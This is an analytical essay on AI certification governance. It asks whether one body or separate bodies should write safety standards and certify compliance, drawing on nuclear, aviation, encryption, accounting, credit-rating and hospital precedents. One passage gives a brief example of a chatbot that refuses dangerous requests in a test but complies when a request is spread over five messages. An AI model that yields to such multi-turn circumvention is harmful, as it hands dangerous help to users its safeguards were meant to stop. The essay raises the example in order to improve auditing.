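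The objection to premise 2 is that in a young field a test may be the only one because nobody else has managed to devise another. Forbidding its author to require it could leave the standard with no usable test. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should choose their own metrics, ways of drawing out a model's behaviour and criteria for success, since a fixed method might lock in immature practice. It also recommends that they document their methods well enough for another auditor to reproduce them. Reproducibility separates a good test from a commercial barrier, because if competitors can license the test on reasonable terms and get the same results, its author gains little from requiring it. Several certifiers can hold the same test questions in confidence, so the questions can stay secret from developers.

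Role separation addresses this problem better than the one in premise 1. A standard-setter with no test to sell has no reason to prefer one certifier's method. A certifier on the drafting committee may still push for its own method, but its competitors are likely to be on the committee too, with good reason to object.

### Admitting that the standard is flawed

Premise 3 concerns what happens after the certificates are sold. In the strict-standard example, the certifier has certified five developers. It then discovers that it missed a serious risk and that certified chatbots are causing harm. If it discloses this, the value of a certificate falls to 3. Compliance costs stay the same, so only two developers find it worth renewing, and fee income drops from 5 to 2. The five developers have also spent a total of 15 on compliance and will not want to hear that much of it was wasted.

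Staying silent is also risky, because the certifier earns nothing if someone else exposes the flaw and the certificate becomes worthless. But over a single year, the certifier still earns more on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. That chance may be much lower for a flaw that only the certifier's own audit files reveal.

The closest thing to a formal model of premise 3 is an argument by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, summarised in *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000). An investigator can look for evidence for decision A and evidence for decision B. Rewards can depend only on the decision, and if the investigator finds both kinds of evidence, no decision is made and the reward is smaller. An investigator who has found evidence for A therefore has no incentive to look for evidence for B. Two investigators,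 each looking for evidence for only one side, avoid this problem as long as they do not collude. Similarly, a certifier that has shown that a chatbot meets the standard has no reason to look for evidence that meeting it means little.

This argument supports giving a third party the job of finding faults in the standard, rather than separating the standard-setter from the certifier, since neither has that job. A separate certifier would have sold the same certificates as a combined body, and would lose the same income if the standard turned out to be flawed. A separate standard-setter could admit the flaw without losing any fees, but it might never learn of it, because the evidence tends to be in the certifier's files. An accident investigator or a team of outside researchers with access to those files would fit the argument better.

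Certificates that lapse more easily would also help, because the certifier would have less to lose by telling the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety configuration and how customers get access to it. If one of these changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count. The proposed conditions mostly concern the product, so a scheme would also have to require a review when a new weakness is found in the standard.

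### The price of capturing one body or two

The best-known formal argument for premise 4 is in Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a firm profits from knowing more about its own business than the government does, and the government employs regulators to find out what the firm knows. A self-interested regulator who finds something can offer to keep quiet in return for a share of the firm's profit. To prevent this, the government has to pay regulators at least as much for evidence as they could get in bribes.

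In an invented example, the firm gains 10 if two pieces of evidence about it both stay hidden, but only 2 if one of them comes out. A single regulator that holds both can demand up to 10 from the firm for its silence, so the government has to offer the regulator slightly more than 10 to disclose the evidence.

If each piece goes to a different regulator, neither knows whether the other will report. If the other does, silence about the remaining piece is worth only 2 to the firm, so a regulator that wants to be sure the firm will accept its offer can ask for at most 2. A reward of slightly more than 2 for each regulator, or slightly more than 4 in total, is therefore enough to keep both honest. Aubert and Laffont explain that a regulator that refuses to collude also makes collusion harder for the other, which saves the government money.

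The result fails if the two regulators pool their evidence and make a joint demand, because they can then ask for 10 again. Aubert and Laffont call it naive to assume that regulators will not collude, though they expect collusion to be imperfect when each regulator knows things the other does not. The result also depends on regulators making only offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to bet on the other's silence could ask for as much as 8, and a reward of 2 would not stop it. Finally, the result requires a government that sets the rewards in response to the threat. Without one, each corrupt official may take a separate bribe. In private certification, usually nobody pays the standard-setter or the certifier for evidence against a developer.

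Another difference is that Laffont and Martimort divide the monitoring of one firm between two regulators, while role separation has one body write the standard and another do all the monitoring. The standard-setter may therefore have no evidence about the developer to hide or reveal. A developer with an unsafe model can get certified either by weakening the standard or by finding a lenient certifier.

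Aubert and Laffont, discussing honest mistakes, consider two people who each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad project. If both must approve it, the project gets through 1% of the time. If approval from either is enough, it gets through 19% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to capture if a developer has an independent 10% chance of capturing any one body. If the standard-setter and the certifier are separate and capturing either is enough, the developer succeeds 19% of the time. If one body does both jobs and is no easier to capture, the developer succeeds 10% of the time. On these assumptions, separation makes the developer more likely to succeed, which is the opposite of what premise 4 claims.

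Its defenders can reply that the two bodies can check each other. A certifier could refuse to certify against a requirement it considers empty, and a standard-setter could review how certifiers apply its text. If each body were certain to resist when the other was captured, the developer would have to capture both, and its chance of success would fall to 1%. The premise therefore depends on powers of review that separating the roles does not create by itself. The defenders can also argue that capturing the standard does more damage than capturing a certifier, because it undermines every certificate rather than just those one certifier issues. That is a reason to protect the drafting committee in particular, since a single member can be enough to compromise it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, a case that reached the US Supreme Court, a company used its employee's position on an engineering society's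 committee to obtain an interpretation of the boiler code that hurt a competitor.

Some evidence suggests that splitting an agency weakens industry's influence. Marín Uribe and Sicotte, in *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, studied how investors reacted when the United States divided one maritime agency's duties between two. Investors treated the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as Laffont and Martimort's theory predicts, and some signs suggested that exporting industries gained. These reactions show what investors expected, which may differ from how the two agencies later behaved. The study also covers only one case, involving public agencies with legal powers that most certifiers lack.

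A formal split may not be necessary. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, find that giving each of two related markets its own regulator reduces lobbying but worsens coordination. They add that one agency could achieve the same outcome with two divisions that have separate mandates and do not cooperate. That would support having separate teams inside one organisation, the weakest degree of role separation, if a shared director could be trusted not to interfere.

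For AI, independence between the two bodies may be the hardest condition to meet. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation of AI now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely decide who tests their models, who pays and what becomes public. The standard-setters and accreditors in this field are still new. If both bodies depend on the same few developers for funding, experts and access, those developers could use the same leverage to capture both.

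Kalkar and colleagues also describe a kind of capture without bribery, in which a verifier's own politics or ideology decides which risks count. They discuss independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. They think lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need checking, and IVOs should apply those criteria without deciding for themselves which risks call for regulation. This argument for separation rests on who has the authority to make such choices, not on who is easier to capture, so it would apply even to a perfectly honest verifier.

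### Bodies that do not live on fees

Premises 1 and 2 hold only for bodies whose income grows with the certificates or tests they sell. If a public levy funds the imaginary Harbour Institute, issuing more certificates brings it more work but no more money. The Institute might favour its own tests out of habit or pride, but it could not profit from shutting out a rival. But an agency whose budget follows its caseload has much the same incentive as a company that charges fees, and so does a charity whose donors are the developers it certifies.

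Premise 3 holds in full only for fee-funded bodies, since the others have no sales to lose. A weaker version applies to any body that certifies compliance with a standard it wrote, including the levy-funded Institute, which still has an interest in defending that standard.

Premise 4 does not depend on fees, because a developer can also win over a tax-funded agency by offering jobs or by being its only source of technical information. A second body makes this harder only if it can see what the first is doing and has the power to object.

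## The case for letting one body do both

Splitting the two roles separates the people who write requirements from those who find out whether the requirements work. Defenders of combined bodies argue that this split makes standards worse, wastes scarce experts, blurs responsibility and leaves drafting underfunded.

### What testers find out first

Suppose the Harbour Institute's standard requires chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A tester finds that a model refuses every request in the prescribed test but complies when she spreads one of those requests over five messages. The model passes, but she has found a gap in the standard that its drafters don't know about. If she works for the Institute, she can show them her transcripts and help them write a better clause. If she works for a separate certifier, her contract with the developer may forbid her to share the transcripts, and nobody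 pays her to write up the problem.

Testing can uncover many flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a validation programme for encryption products in which private laboratories do the testing. According to NIST's 2011 *CMVP handout*, 61% of the products submitted had security flaws, which their makers corrected during testing. Those flaws were in the products, but a requirement that many makers get wrong may itself be badly written.

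NIST had this figure because it collected quarterly statistics from the laboratories, which were separate organisations. A standard-setter can therefore learn from testers it does not employ, provided that they have a duty to report and their contracts with developers allow it. Quarterly statistics would not show how the tester came to try five messages, so she would also need a way to talk to the drafters, such as a seat on their committee. Working in the same building makes that conversation easier, but a director may still be unwilling to act on it after the Institute has sold certificates based on the old clause.

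### A small pool of experts

The people who can write a good test for a frontier model may be the same people who can run it. Suppose a country has 24 of them, and keeping the standard up to date takes four person-years each year. A combined body has 20 person-years left for testing. A separate standard-setter needs at least one specialist for each subject in the standard, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or deception by the model. If there are eight subjects, it must employ eight people but has drafting work for only four. That leaves 16 people for the certifier, which can do a fifth less testing than the combined body.

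Separating the two roles wastes the drafters' spare time, but less of it if they have other useful work. They could investigate incidents involving certified models, which would also give the standard-setter its own evidence. They could work part-time for the certifier, but then the same people would be working for both bodies. Standards committees usually borrow experts for a few days at a time while the experts' employers keep paying them, but in AI many of those employers are the developers.

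Merging the two bodies does not train more experts, and developers can outbid a combined body for staff as easily as two separate ones. Government AI institutes recruit from the same pool. An authority that is short of experts may leave more of the checking to the companies it oversees, as the US aviation regulator did with much of the Boeing 737 MAX. The shortage is a good reason not to set up two full teams of evaluators, but it does not justify putting one director in charge of both writing standards and certifying compliance.

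### Responsibility and money

If separate bodies write a standard and certify compliance with it, they can blame each other when a certified chatbot does harm. The certifier can say it applied the standard correctly, the standard-setter can say a competent auditor would have caught the problem, and both may be right. A combined body cannot shift the blame this way, and a court or minister who wants an explanation knows whom to ask.

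But a combined body may not explain a failure honestly. It holds the audit files and the drafting history, and it can say what a vague clause was supposed to mean. It may prefer to blame a single audit rather than the standard behind all its certificates. If two separate bodies blame each other, an investigator at least has two accounts to compare. Making one body responsible helps most when someone outside it can read its files, reverse its decisions and punish it for failures.

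A safety standard is most useful when anyone can read it for free, but then there is no sales income to pay its drafters. The encryption programme, by contrast, now relies on requirements that ISO and IEC sell for one reader's personal use. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, buyers may not pass copies on, though NIST gives away a limited number to help researchers and small organisations. Income from certification could pay for a free standard, much as BSI's commercial businesses cover losses on its standards work.

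A standard-setter could collect that money without controlling certification, by charging every certifier that uses its text a fixed annual fee. Unlike a royalty on each certificate, a fixed fee would give it little reason to make the standard easy to pass, unless a stricter standard drove some certifiers out of business.

### Two public authorities that do both

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes binding safety regulations for reactors and decides whether to license each one. Companies pay for most of its work. By law, it must recover about 100% of its annual budget, excluding some activities, from applicants and licence holders, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* gives the 2026 budget as $971.5 million. The NRC put the exclusions at $152.1 million when it proposed the fees, so the industry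 would pay roughly $819 million, or 84%.

Although the NRC charges fees to its licence holders, it cannot enlarge its budget by licensing more reactors. In this respect it differs from the certifier in premise 1, which gains from a standard that more clients can pass. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC then sets fees to cover it, so each additional licence holder reduces the bill for the others. Applicants pay for staff time, at $337 an hour in 2026, whether the NRC approves or refuses the licence. They also cannot take an American reactor to a more lenient regulator.

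Fees still put pressure on the NRC, mainly to work faster. Companies that pay by the hour want fewer hours, and they can lobby Congress and the President for quicker reviews. The NRC notes that its 2026 fee rule supports an executive order on streamlining the agency. The rule sets fixed caps on what applicants pay for licensing and other services. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC collects nothing more from that applicant for further work, so managers have a reason to finish.

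Several outside bodies can correct the NRC. Applicants and people whose interests a licence would affect, such as the neighbours of a planned reactor, can ask for a hearing. Administrative judges inside the agency usually hear the case first, the commissioners can review the result, and a federal appeals court can overturn it. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that only parties to the agency's proceeding can go to court. The President nominates the five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reports on the NRC's major rules, and its *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* covers the 2026 fees. These reports mostly check whether an agency followed the required procedure.

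The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it, giving its research and development work to a new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and both rule-writing and licensing to the NRC. Congress thus separated promotion from regulation but let the regulator apply its own rules. This precedent is an argument against letting a ministry that courts AI companies certify their models, but not against letting a certifier write standards. The NRC now gives developers of advanced reactors a discount, charging them $154 an hour for some work, which somewhat blurs the separation by making it cheaper to enter the industry.

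The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has less power over its rules because it drafts them but the European Commission adopts the binding ones. EASA does issue its own certification specifications, detailed technical standards for aircraft and engines, and it approves designs against them. EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) forecasts €171.3 million from fees and charges, 27% more than in 2024, and €45.2 million from the EU budget.

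More applications can therefore bring EASA more money, which makes it more like a private certifier than the NRC is. But the Commission sets the fees, as EASA explains, and a manufacturer that needs EU approval for a new airliner cannot get it from a competing agency. EASA also seems to keep most of its certification money in certification, so it is a poor example of certification paying for rules that nobody else will fund. It put part of an accumulated fee surplus toward paying national authorities and other qualified bodies for certification and oversight work (EASA, 2026). To fund EASA's regulatory tasks in air traffic management, a study group on the agency's finances proposed separate charges on airspace users, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, a note from ERA, a European airline association.

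A company that EASA turns down can go to an independent board of appeal and then to the EU's courts. Other people can appeal only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, a test ordinary passengers would rarely meet. Representatives of the member states and the Commission sit on EASA's management board, the European Court of Auditors examines its accounts, and the European Parliament votes each year on whether to approve how it spent its budget.

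Both authorities have written detailed safety rules and applied them for decades, so one body can do both jobs. But their record does not show that combining the roles made reactors or aircraft safer, because neither industry offers a comparison with similar rules and a separate certifier. A private AI scheme that combined the roles would also lack most of the safeguards that make the arrangement tolerable. It would set its own prices, its clients could leave, and people whom a certified model might harm would usually have no right to appeal.

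### Encryption: private tests and a public decision

Encryption has a middle arrangement, in which private firms test and a public body decides. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data. When US federal agencies use encryption to protect sensitive data, the module must have a validation under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) treats data that any other module has encrypted as though it were plain text. NIST runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, a module goes through roughly these stages:

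1. The maker hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against each requirement.
3. The laboratory sends the programme a report and a signed letter recommending validation, and NIST collects a review fee.
4. Programme staff make a quick first check. Once the laboratory has fixed any gaps in the report, the module waits for a full review.
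5. Reviewers read the report and send comments, which the laboratory answers, with further tests if necessary.
6. After a last joint check, the programme assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list.

NIST is in substance the certifier, because its validation programme decides which products receive certificates, although NIST maintains that it only validates laboratories' results and does not certify products. It also controls much of the rest of the process, apart from the testing, which outside laboratories do. Another NIST programme accredits those laboratories, as NIST's *Testing Laboratories* explains. NIST used to write all the requirements too. The current version, FIPS 140-3, refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, but the validation programme can add, change or delete test requirements and replace the standard's lists of approved encryption methods.

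This split deals with part of the client-independence problem. The laboratory has the usual reason to be lenient, because the maker chooses and pays it, but it cannot issue the certificate. Reviewers the maker did not choose read the laboratory's report before a certificate is issued. NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the security level, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in 2019. It can add $3,000 or $4,000 if a report takes extra time because it is complex or badly prepared.

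The government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation took 728 days in May 2024, according to monitoring data in *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through the process. The programme responded by offering interim certificates. atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* explains that these lasted two years instead of the usual five and gave less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. To free up staff, the programme also spent less time on other work, including requests for guidance on what a requirement means. The backlog of approvals therefore got in the way of close contact between testers and the people who interpret the standard, which is supposed to be an advantage of combining the roles.

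Testing takes only two to four months, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), slides from a testing laboratory. Lawlor counted 23 laboratories worldwide but only about 15 people in the government programme. One Amazon module, for example, appeared in the queue on 24 May 2025 and reached the final check 377 days later. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows it spent 329 of those days waiting for a review, 25 under review and 23 in the exchange of comments.

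If that module is typical, most of the delay comes from the shortage of reviewers, and little comes from coordination between two organisations. A single body with the same 15 people would also have had a queue, and those people would have had to do the testing too. A body that trusted its own testers could skip much of the 48 days of review and comments, but it would lose the check on a lenient tester.

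The queue has since shortened. It held 244 modules on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Of the 172 modules named in the November list, 69 were under review, 65 were back with the laboratories and only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those 13 had been waiting for less than five weeks. According to Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026), the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May. By 18 November it had reached the comment stage, a stage the Amazon module took almost a year to reach.

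NIST has been trying to reduce the manual work. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a laboratory's submission and reports inconsistencies immediately, so that a reviewer does not have to find them. According to Lawlor, the programme also planned narrower reviews for some simple modules, so some of the extra speed may have come from checking less.

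Six months would still be a long time in AI, because developers often replace a frontier model within a year. A certificate issued six months after testing might cover a model that many customers were about to stop using.

### Shared information or shared control

Communication between NIST and the laboratories sometimes fails. Geomys, a company that maintains encryption software for the Go programming language, had a submission delayed in early 2026 because its laboratory had not asked it for data that NIST's new test procedures might require. Geomys had relied on the laboratory's advice because the procedures did not appear to be public, according to its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026). Merging the laboratory into NIST might have prevented the mistake, but publishing the procedures would have been simpler.

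Getting feedback from testers also mostly requires a good way for them to reach the standard-setter. When laboratories, makers or others ask how a requirement applies to a new kind of module, NIST may answer with public guidance. A separate AI standard-setter could do the same for several competing certifiers. It would then make the final decision on what "robust" means without deciding whether a particular chatbot is robust.

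Sharing scarce experts takes a little more than sharing information, because some of them have to work for both bodies. They can do this without giving either body power over the other if no expert assesses a model against a clause they drafted. A government that supervises both bodies could also hold them jointly accountable, if it can see both sets of files and order changes.

Emergencies are harder to handle when the two bodies are separate. If a tester discovers that five messages can defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a combined body can rewrite the requirement and withdraw the certificates on the same day. A separate certifier would have to suspend a developer that had met every written requirement, and the developer could fairly object. The two bodies could agree in advance that the certifier may suspend certificates over a serious danger that the standard overlooks, and that the suspension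 ends after 30 days unless the standard-setter confirms it. This would be almost as fast, and it would prevent one body from changing the rules and punishing a developer under them without anyone else's consent.

Setting a standard and testing against it are hardest to separate when the test has no fixed questions. A skilled tester chooses each question after seeing the model's last answer, and asking harder questions amounts to applying a stricter standard. So even if a separate body decides in advance how much harm is acceptable, how long the tester must search and what counts as a failure, the tester still sets part of the standard while applying it. An outside body can check the tester's work only if it can read the complete record of the test, and ideally a second team would repeat the test.

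## Cases where one body wrote the rules and judged compliance

Whoever interprets a standard can decide which products pass without changing its wording. In 1971 two members of an American engineering committee used that power against a competitor, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

### A letter about a boiler part

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, writes a boiler code that most US states have adopted as law. A boiler that runs dry can explode, so one paragraph of the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its competitor Hydrolevel sold one with a short time delay, so that surging water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an established McDonnell & Miller customer.

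John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted, revised and interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler inspection and insurance company. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the two men drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin as chairman, and he wrote the reply. Because he treated the reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

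Hardin wrote that with a time delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level. He was wrong, because a cutoff mounted high enough would still act in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. ASME later investigated and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role became known when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

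The Court upheld ASME's liability under antitrust law by six votes to three, although James and Hardin had not acted for its benefit. Five justices relied on *apparent authority*, the rule that an organisation answers for people who appear to speak for it. Customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and only ASME could supervise everyone who used that reputation. If ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would be safest not checking what those people did. Justice Powell, dissenting, warned that ASME, which received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code, might stop answering them. The majority replied that ASME had already found a better remedy when it began publishing every written question with its answer. In a few instances, the review before publication had led to corrections.

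The case ended in a $4.75 million settlement, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case for engineers. McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's employer had settled earlier for a total of $800,000, about a sixth of what ASME paid.

Certification had little to do with the harm. James and Hardin needed only the power to interpret the code, which they would have had even if ASME had never certified anything, and a separate certifier would probably have followed their letter. Ruling on a feature only one competitor sells comes close to judging that competitor's product, but every standard-setter has to answer questions about its text. ASME had no rule to stop people from answering questions in which they had an interest. The financial conflict of interest came from the committee members' salaries. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his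 skill in getting code committees to "legislate" in favour of the company's products.

ASME also certified manufacturers, issuing the certificates that allowed them to stamp their boilers as meeting its code. The US government sued ASME over this certification in 1970, and the consent judgment in the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York's *United States v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1972) required it to offer its stamp to foreign manufacturers on equal terms. The court heard no evidence and made no findings, so the judgment does not prove that ASME had excluded anyone. A separate certifier that controlled the only accepted stamp could also have excluded manufacturers.

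Neither case led ASME to split the roles. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Nuclear Facility Components* (2023) still reserves its certification mark for firms that hold an ASME certificate. Members of its standards and certification committees now must accept a conflict-of-interest policy, according to a presentation by ASME (2014).

### Accountants lose two powers

Accounting standards determine how a company reports its profits and debts, and the company pays an auditor to give an opinion on whether it has followed them. Until 1973, American auditors also largely wrote those standards, through the Accounting Principles Board of their professional institute. Board members served part-time while keeping their jobs, many of them at the large audit firms whose clients had to follow the standards.

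The board was easily pressured. In 1962 it decided how companies should record a new tax credit, but some large audit firms objected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, declined to enforce the decision. The board gave way in 1964. In 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced it, with seven full-time members who had to leave their previous employers.

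The reform separated the two roles and ended the auditors' direct control of the rules, but companies could still put pressure on the rule-writers. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies count employees' stock options as a cost. Companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the proposal, and FASB backed down and required only disclosure. It took another ten years to make companies count the options as a cost. The old board was therefore weak partly because auditors both wrote the rules and judged compliance, and partly because the companies subject to the rules were powerful, as they still were after the reform.

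Separate accounting standards also did not prevent the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron had kept large debts off its books, partly by exploiting the rules on related entities and partly by breaking them. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000. The accounting profession still wrote the standards for conducting audits, and the large firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review a month after Enron went bankrupt.

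Congress responded in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some people now propose as a model for overseeing AI developers. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026) explains that the PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and takes enforcement action against them. Congress therefore combined rule-writing and checking again after self-regulation had failed, but in a new body with different control and funding. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee, which for 2026 is $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. An audit firm cannot punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by taking its business elsewhere.

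An audit firm can still try to win over its regulator's staff. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the matter in 2019. Moving the PCAOB's standards work to a separate body would not have prevented the leak, which involved only inspections.

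The PCAOB has a different weakness, its dependence on the SEC. The SEC must approve both the board's budget and its standards before they take effect, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. In early 2026 the SEC replaced four of the five board members. It also cut the budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called this "a crucial check on the considerable authority" the board has over audit firms.

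In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member argued for inspecting firms' systems of quality management instead of individual audits, a change that would require fewer inspectors. ISO/IEC 42001 audits take much the same approach to AI developers.

The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and penalizes violations, so a government that wants lighter oversight can weaken all three functions by replacing one board. Moving some of that work to a second board would have added little protection if the SEC oversaw that board too, as it already oversees FASB, which sets accounting standards.

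### Ratings on the agencies' own criteria

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch write their own criteria for each grade, apply them and publish the result. Until about 1970 they made their money by selling ratings to investors. Since then, issuers (the companies and banks that sell the debt) have paid for most ratings. Meanwhile, US regulators had begun writing ratings into their rules, such as those on what money market funds could hold, so an issuer needed a good rating whether or not investors trusted the rating.

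In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers. The safest layer was paid first and usually received the top grade, AAA. Credit rating agencies used their own models to determine how large that layer could be. A bank could take its deal to whichever agency allowed the largest AAA layer, and an agency usually collected its full fee only if it rated the deal. Rating structured products like these brought in more than two fifths of Moody's revenue in 2006. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA that year later lost the grade.

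Two later settlements help show how much of this came from the criteria. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to the US government and a group of states, and acknowledged that its decisions on testing and introducing updates to one of its models had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. This is close to premise 1 of the case for separation, that a certifier gains from a standard more clients can pass. A body that earned nothing from ratings would have lacked this reason to delay a stricter model.

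Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017 and acknowledged that it had rated some products by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, without telling the public. Having another body write the standard would not have removed the temptation to apply a more lenient one, but an outside author with access to the rating files might have noticed the difference.

The rating agencies' history also suggests that combining the two roles was not the only cause of their failures. They had written their own criteria since 1909, and for about sixty years their main customers were investors. Even after issuers began to pay, ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better in the crisis than ratings of mortgage securities. In the mortgage business, a few banks brought the agencies deal after deal, and the product was new, with models that had never been tested by a nationwide fall in house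 prices. Certifiers of frontier AI would also have a few large clients and would be judging a product with a short record.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let credit rating agencies continue both to write rating criteria and to apply them. It requires them to keep sales staff out of rating decisions, have their boards approve the criteria and disclose material changes to them. It also required regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules. But US law still forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of the criteria, and issuers still pay for their ratings. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, which would have stopped banks from shopping around for favorable ratings. The final Act instead required a study of the idea, which the SEC has never adopted.

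One argument against having a single outside body write the criteria is that if all three agencies had used the same official model and it had been wrong about house prices, investors could not have found a second opinion. But the agencies' own models shared much the same error anyway, so competition gave investors less protection than it appeared to offer.

### Hospitals that pay their inspector

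US hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, writes these conditions. A state agency can inspect a hospital against them, or the hospital can pay a private body to inspect it against the body's own standards, which must be at least as strict. The largest of these bodies is the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that writes standards, sends inspectors and decides whether a hospital passes. Hospitals call the result "accreditation", and the equivalent term in AI standards is "certification".

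CMS has checked the private bodies by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals afterwards. An inspection counts as a disparity if the state finds even one serious deficiency that the private inspectors missed. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) reports an average disparity rate of 42% for hospitals in the 2019 fiscal year, five percentage points lower than the year before. This does not mean that the private inspectors overlooked 42% of serious problems, because the rate counts inspections rather than deficiencies, and conditions can change between visits. The rate for home health agencies was 8%, although they too pay private bodies that write their own standards. The arrangement of roles and fees therefore cannot alone explain the gap, some of which may exist because hospitals have more to inspect.

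*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) examined whether accreditation is linked to better outcomes for patients. It covered about 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the hospitals, other private bodies had accredited 490, and state agencies had inspected the remaining 1,063. The study compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital characteristics such as size and teaching status.

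| Outcome | Private accreditation | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Of the four differences in deaths and readmissions, only the one in medical readmissions was statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, but Lam and colleagues had set the significance threshold at 0.0125 because they were making four comparisons. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly but significantly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its private competitors.

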